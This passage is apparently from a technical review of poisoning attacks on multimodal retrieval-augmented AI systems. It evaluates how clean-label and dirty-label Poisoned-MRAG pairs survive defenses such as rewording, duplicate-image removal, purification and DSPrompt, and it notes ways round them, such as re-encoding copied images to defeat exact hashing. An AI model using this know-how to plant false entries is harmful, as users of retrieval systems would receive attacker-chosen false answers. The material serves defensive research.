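The same approach would probably be harder with images. In the earlier toy calculation, a genuine entry about the Boeing 707 scored 0.65. Putting the question at the front might raise its text match to 0.8 and its score to 0.80, but the dirty-label pair would still score higher, at 0.90. Added entries could then reach the VLM only if k were larger than N. Zhang and colleagues did not try this in their multimodal test.

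### How far the numbers can be trusted

Fifty queries is a small sample, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. On a single VLM, a success rate of 0.98 means 49 out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to nearly 100%. For 45 out of 50, the interval is about 79% to 96%. Averaging over eight VLMs only partly reduces this uncertainty, because they all answer the same 50 queries. The basic finding still holds, since an attack that works on 80% of its targets is serious.

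The choice of queries is a bigger concern. *Poisoned-MRAG* reports a retrieval recall of 1.00 without an attack, meaning the retriever found the relevant entries every time. This is far higher than one would expect from CLIP-SF, which placed a correct entry in the top five for fewer than half of the InfoSeek queries in tests by Wei and colleagues. The pool in those tests was more than ten times larger, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

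Zhang and colleagues describe the original selection as random. If the retriever succeeded on 90% of queries in the smaller database, a random set of 50 would give a perfect score only about once in 200 tries. It seems more likely that the researchers either kept queries for which retrieval already worked or used a generous measure of recall.

Selecting queries this way would make the attack look more damaging, because accuracy starts at 0.94, and a system that often retrieves the wrong entry has less accuracy to lose. But it would also make the attack harder, because the poisoned pairs always compete with a genuine entry that matches the query well. On ordinary queries, the poisoned pairs might be retrieved even more easily.

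The target answers are also artificial. An invented name like Aerovision Industries keeps the measurement clean, but a real attacker would more often want to promote an existing company or discredit a real product. In that case, the VLM may have learned facts that conflict with the claim, but a familiar name could also be more believable than an invented one. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

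Attack success also depends on the model that generates the false text. When Zhang and colleagues switched that model from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 for text-only PoisonedRAG, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.62 to 0.84. When GPT-4o-mini generated the text, it had often failed to produce a working passage within the permitted number of tries. Results from 2025 could therefore understate what an attacker can do with a better text generator, even if newer VLMs are also better at rejecting false claims.

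The net effect of those two trends is unclear. Neither the original tests nor the rerun includes a VLM released after April 2025, and Liang and colleagues tested newer models only against their own image-based attack. The original figures all come from the March 2025 preprint, so the later version cited as "MRAG-Corrupter" may contain different ones.

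## Trials of defenses

*Poisoned-MRAG* tests four defenses, one at a time: rewording the user's question, deleting duplicate images, changing how the system searches, and cleaning the stored images. None stops both variants of the attack without unacceptable drawbacks. These tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the default VLM, so the attack's success rates without a defense differ slightly from the eight-model averages given earlier.

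### Rewording the question

Every poisoned text opens with the question the attacker expects, so rewording the question before the search should weaken the match. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 write five new versions of each target question and left the image unchanged.

On InfoSeek, rewording lowered the clean-label ASR-G from 0.94 to 0.74. The dirty-label ASR-G fell only from 0.98 to 0.95, and its poisoned pairs still filled the top three places, presumably because the copied photo made up for the weaker text match. On OVEN, rewording hardly affected either variant, with the clean-label ASR-G falling from 0.88 to 0.87.

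Another experiment in the paper may explain why the two datasets differ. When the researchers left the question out of the clean-label texts, ASR-R dropped to 0.42 on InfoSeek but only to 0.71 on OVEN. Retrieval therefore depends more on the question on InfoSeek, so rewording the question can disrupt it more.

Stripping opening questions from stored entries might also be a defense, though the paper does not propose it. Without the question, the clean-label attack in that experiment succeeded on only 32% of InfoSeek queries, but the dirty-label attack still succeeded on 76%.

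The rewording results are also relevant to the objection that attackers cannot know what users will ask. A dirty-label attacker apparently doesn't need the exact wording, at least when the user submits the expected photo.

Rewording also fails against other attacks on multimodal RAG. Ha and colleagues found it ineffective against MM-PoisonRAG, and Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, found the same for an attack that changes only the text attached to an image. Rewording adds only one language-model call per question, but *Poisoned-MRAG* does not report how it affects accuracy when there is no attack.

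### Removing duplicate images

Dirty-label pairs share the same image. To detect them, the researchers computed a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents, for every image and deleted pairs whose image had the same hash as another pair's.

This had no effect on the clean-label variant, whose images all differ. For the dirty-label variant, one of the five pairs survived:

| Dataset | ASR-R | ASR-G | ACC under attack |
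|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 1.00 → 0.33 | 0.98 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.42 |
| OVEN | 1.00 → 0.33 | 0.96 → 0.78 | 0.02 → 0.12 |

An ASR-R of 0.33 means that the surviving pair took one of the three places for essentially every query. That single pair produced the target answer for more than half of the InfoSeek queries and more than three quarters of the OVEN queries, even though the other two entries were genuine. PoisonedRAG did far worse alongside truthful texts in the text-only tests by Zhang and colleagues. The models and questions differ, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that a VLM gives extra weight to an entry that contains the user's own photo.

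Exact hashing detects only files that are identical byte for byte. Two copies of a photo saved at different quality settings have unrelated hashes, even though they look the same to a person and a retriever treats them almost identically. Perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar-looking images, would be harder to evade, but *Poisoned-MRAG* does not test them. Even a perfect duplicate filter would leave one copy of each image in place.

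The filter requires negligible computation. The greater drawback is that it could delete genuine entries, since an encyclopedia may use one picture for several passages, and the filter would keep only one of them. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the filtered knowledge base without an attack, so the size of this loss is unknown.

### Changing how the system searches

The third defense searches with only the user's image or only the question, or searches with each separately and merges the results. The stored entries remain image-text pairs. The researchers tested this on 20 queries from each dataset, with these results on InfoSeek:

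| What the system searches with | Clean-label ASR-G | Dirty-label ASR-G | ACC without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question together (no defense) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Image only | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Question only | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Each separately, results merged | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

With only 20 queries, each one changes the rate by five percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 0.40 runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. But the losses in accuracy are too large to be due to chance.

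Searching with the question alone weakens the dirty-label variant most, because the copied photo no longer has a query photo to match. Accuracy without an attack also falls to 0.15, because a question such as "Who is the developer of this aircraft?" fits thousands of entries. On OVEN, the same change cuts both variants' success rates to about 0.20, but the system gives almost no correct answers even without an attack.

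The clean-label variant has a higher ASR-R than the dirty-label variant in a question-only search (0.57 versus 0.30), probably because its perturbation also brings the image closer to the question.

Merging the two searches gives the VLM six entries, three from each, so the share of poisoned entries is very close to the average of the two separate searches. For the dirty-label variant, the share is 0.62, compared with 0.93 when searching by image alone and 0.30 when searching by question alone. Despite this dilution, the dirty-label attack succeeds as often as it does with the image-only search. Without an attack, merging has the highest accuracy of the three alternatives, but at 0.60 it is far below the original 0.95.

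### Purifying the images

Purification is meant to erase the clean-label perturbation. It applies a linear transformation that destroys fine detail, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to restore the picture's content. The researchers purified all 335,135 images in OVEN along with the attacker's images.

The clean-label ASR-G fell by 0.66, which would take it from 0.88 to about 0.22. The dirty-label ASR-G fell by only 0.04, because a dirty-label image is an ordinary photo with no perturbation to remove. The dirty-label ASR-R fell by 0.27, perhaps because the purified copy no longer matched the user's photo exactly, but enough poisoned pairs remained in the top three to mislead the VLM.

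Purification took about 23 hours on four A100 GPUs, or roughly one second of GPU time per image. *Poisoned-MRAG* presents this as a serious obstacle to large-scale use, but an operator would only need to purify each image once. The loss of accuracy seems worse. Purification lowered accuracy without an attack from 0.82 to 0.70, so users would get more wrong answers even if the system were never attacked.

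An attacker who expected purification might also design a perturbation to survive it. The paper tests only images made without that aim.

### Each defense leaves one variant standing

Purification works against the clean-label variant, and duplicate removal works only against the dirty-label one. Rewording has a modest effect on clean-label pairs on one dataset. An attacker with full access to the retriever can choose either variant, so the operator's risk depends on the more successful one. That variant still succeeds on 95% of queries after rewording, 94% after duplicate removal on InfoSeek, and about 92% after purification on OVEN. A question-only search lowers the success rate to 75%, but causes the loss of accuracy described above.

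Restricting access to the retriever doesn't help the operator much, because rewording and purification barely affect the dirty-label variant that remains.

*Poisoned-MRAG* does not test any combination of defenses. The obvious one to try is purification with duplicate removal, since each addresses a weakness of the other. The operator would need to remove duplicates first, because a diffusion model that uses random noise can make identical files slightly different. Even then, the surviving dirty-label pair might succeed about as often as it did after duplicate removal alone (78% of the time on OVEN).

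### DSPrompt: changing the retriever

DSPrompt, a defense by Liu and colleagues, changes how the retriever scores entries without altering the knowledge base. It is based on the idea that genuine entries score highly because they are relevant, whereas clean-label pairs do so by exploiting the encoder's sensitivity to tiny pixel changes. When Liu and colleagues reproduced the attack, the perturbation raised the average similarity between poisoned pairs and queries from 0.78 to 0.97. Making the encoder less sensitive to such changes should lower the scores of poisoned pairs but not those of genuine entries.

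DSPrompt freezes the encoder, because retraining all of it would take a lot of computation and might damage it. At each layer, DSPrompt adds "soft prompts", short sequences of learned numbers that influence how that layer processes the image or text and are discarded before the next layer. The deeper layers get more of them, because the encoder does most of its matching between images and text there. The soft prompts amount to less than 1% of the encoder's parameters.

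The training is a contest. At each step, a simulated attacker builds poisoned pairs against the current encoder, and the defender adjusts the soft prompts to push them down the ranking. The main part of the defender's loss, for a query q and its genuine entry d⁺, is

−log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ) ],

where s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over poisoned and unrelated entries, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss is small when the genuine entry clearly outscores the others. Suppose there is just one rival, a poisoned pair. If it scores 0.97 and the genuine entry 0.80, the loss is about 2.5. If training changes the scores to 0.53 and 0.64, it drops to about 0.2. A second term applies the same idea with the entry as the starting point and the queries as candidates. A third penalizes any movement of clean embeddings away from their original positions,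 to preserve ordinary retrieval.

Liu and colleagues tested the clean-label variant of Poisoned-MRAG on 50 InfoSeek queries with five poisoned pairs each. They compared DSPrompt with RoCLIP, an earlier method that they adapted to match each retrieved image with the most similar text in the database.

| Defense | Queries with a poisoned pair in the top three | Attack success | Answers that match the unpoisoned system's |
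|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| RoCLIP | 100% | 58% | 56% |
| DSPrompt | 18% | 12% | 70% |

RoCLIP fails because a clean-label attacker makes the image and text agree from the start. DSPrompt does much better, but with it, at least 18% of answers matched neither the attacker's target nor the system's answer before poisoning. The defense may have caused some of these mismatches.

The last two figures in the RoCLIP row add up to 114%, so some answers must count both as attack successes and as matches with the unpoisoned answer. This could happen if the VLM mentions both names and the text matching is lenient. The large difference between RoCLIP and DSPrompt is probably real, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

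Liu and colleagues tested a weaker attack than the original, with a perturbation bound of 16/255, half the default in *Poisoned-MRAG*, although they describe their attacks as having the strength that the original papers reported. The smaller bound probably explains little of why the attack's success rate was only 60% without a defense, since *Poisoned-MRAG* still achieved 88% on InfoSeek with that bound. A more likely cause is that their system gives the VLM only the text of each retrieved entry, cut to 300 characters, which could remove part of the false description.

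They also count the clean-label attack as one that DSPrompt was not trained on. That is true of the specific attack, but many of the simulated training pairs had the same parts: the question, a false answer, a supporting description and an image altered to match the query. The result is therefore weaker evidence that DSPrompt can handle unfamiliar attacks. The test images also appear to target the original encoder, whereas an attacker with full access could target the defended one, as the simulated attacker does during training.

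DSPrompt does not require a separate detector, but it slows queries. In a timing test on another dataset, it increased the average query time from 3.6 seconds to 6.7 seconds. With RoCLIP, the average was 11.1 seconds.

Liu and colleagues did not test the dirty-label variant, and DSPrompt would probably be a weak defense against it. The soft prompts would change the embeddings of the copied photo and the user's photo in the same way, so the two would still match perfectly. DSPrompt could lower the pair's ranking only through its text, perhaps by learning to penalize entries that repeat the question and then answer it.

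### Isolating the retrieved entries

IRAG, a defense that Luo, Feng and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, works after retrieval. According to Liang and colleagues, it isolates the retrieved image-text entries from one another, which limits a poisoned text's influence on the answer. IRAG also examines the images and checks whether each one fits its text.

According to Liu and colleagues, IRAG depends on having several redundant references for each query. This could be a serious limitation against Poisoned-MRAG, because when poisoned pairs take all three places, isolating them from one another would not recover the correct answer. IRAG might do better with a larger k, or after duplicate removal, when two of the three entries are genuine. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested IRAG, so their results do not show whether it stops Poisoned-MRAG or how it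 compares with DSPrompt.

The check for agreement between image and text may not help much either. A clean-label pair is built to pass it. A dirty-label pair combines an image of a real aircraft with text about an aircraft manufacturer, which a general-purpose encoder may score as a reasonable match even though an aviation enthusiast would see the mismatch. Edemacu and Shokri found such checks largely ineffective against their text-only attack, which keeps the genuine image and selects false text that is similar to it.

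### Checking the facts in the text

Poisoned-MRAG puts its false claim openly in the text, so an operator could try to verify the text before storing it. Liang and colleagues tested a two-stage checker in which a detector first looks for attempts to manipulate the model, and a second model then checks factual claims against the web.

In Liang and colleagues' sample, the checker blocked every PoisonedEye entry, because that attack relies on text containing instructions. It also frequently blocked PoisonedRAG and MM-PoisonRAG entries, which present false evidence in words. The comparison did not include Poisoned-MRAG, but that attack's text resembles PoisonedRAG's, so fact-checking would probably catch some of it. The claim about Aerovision Industries, an invented company, might be harder to catch, because a web search would find nothing to confirm it and perhaps nothing that directly contradicts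 it. A checker that blocks whatever it cannot confirm would also reject true entries on obscure subjects. The comparison does not measure these false alarms because it covers only poisoned entries.

The checker did much worse against Vis-Poison, Liang and colleagues' own attack, which puts the false evidence in the image. The system captions each image and checks the caption, which usually describes the overall scene and misses the altered detail. The checker blocked 23% of these captions, and a separate forged-image detector blocked 4% of the images.

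Without these filters, Vis-Poison succeeded on 40% to 65% of queries in knowledge bases of 30,000 images, depending on the retrieval system and the model. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both much newer than any in the original Poisoned-MRAG tests. Even when a model could answer the question correctly without retrieval, the poisoned image led it to the attacker's answer 62% of the time on average. Showing the models three retrieved images instead of one reduced the success rate only from 71% to 63%.
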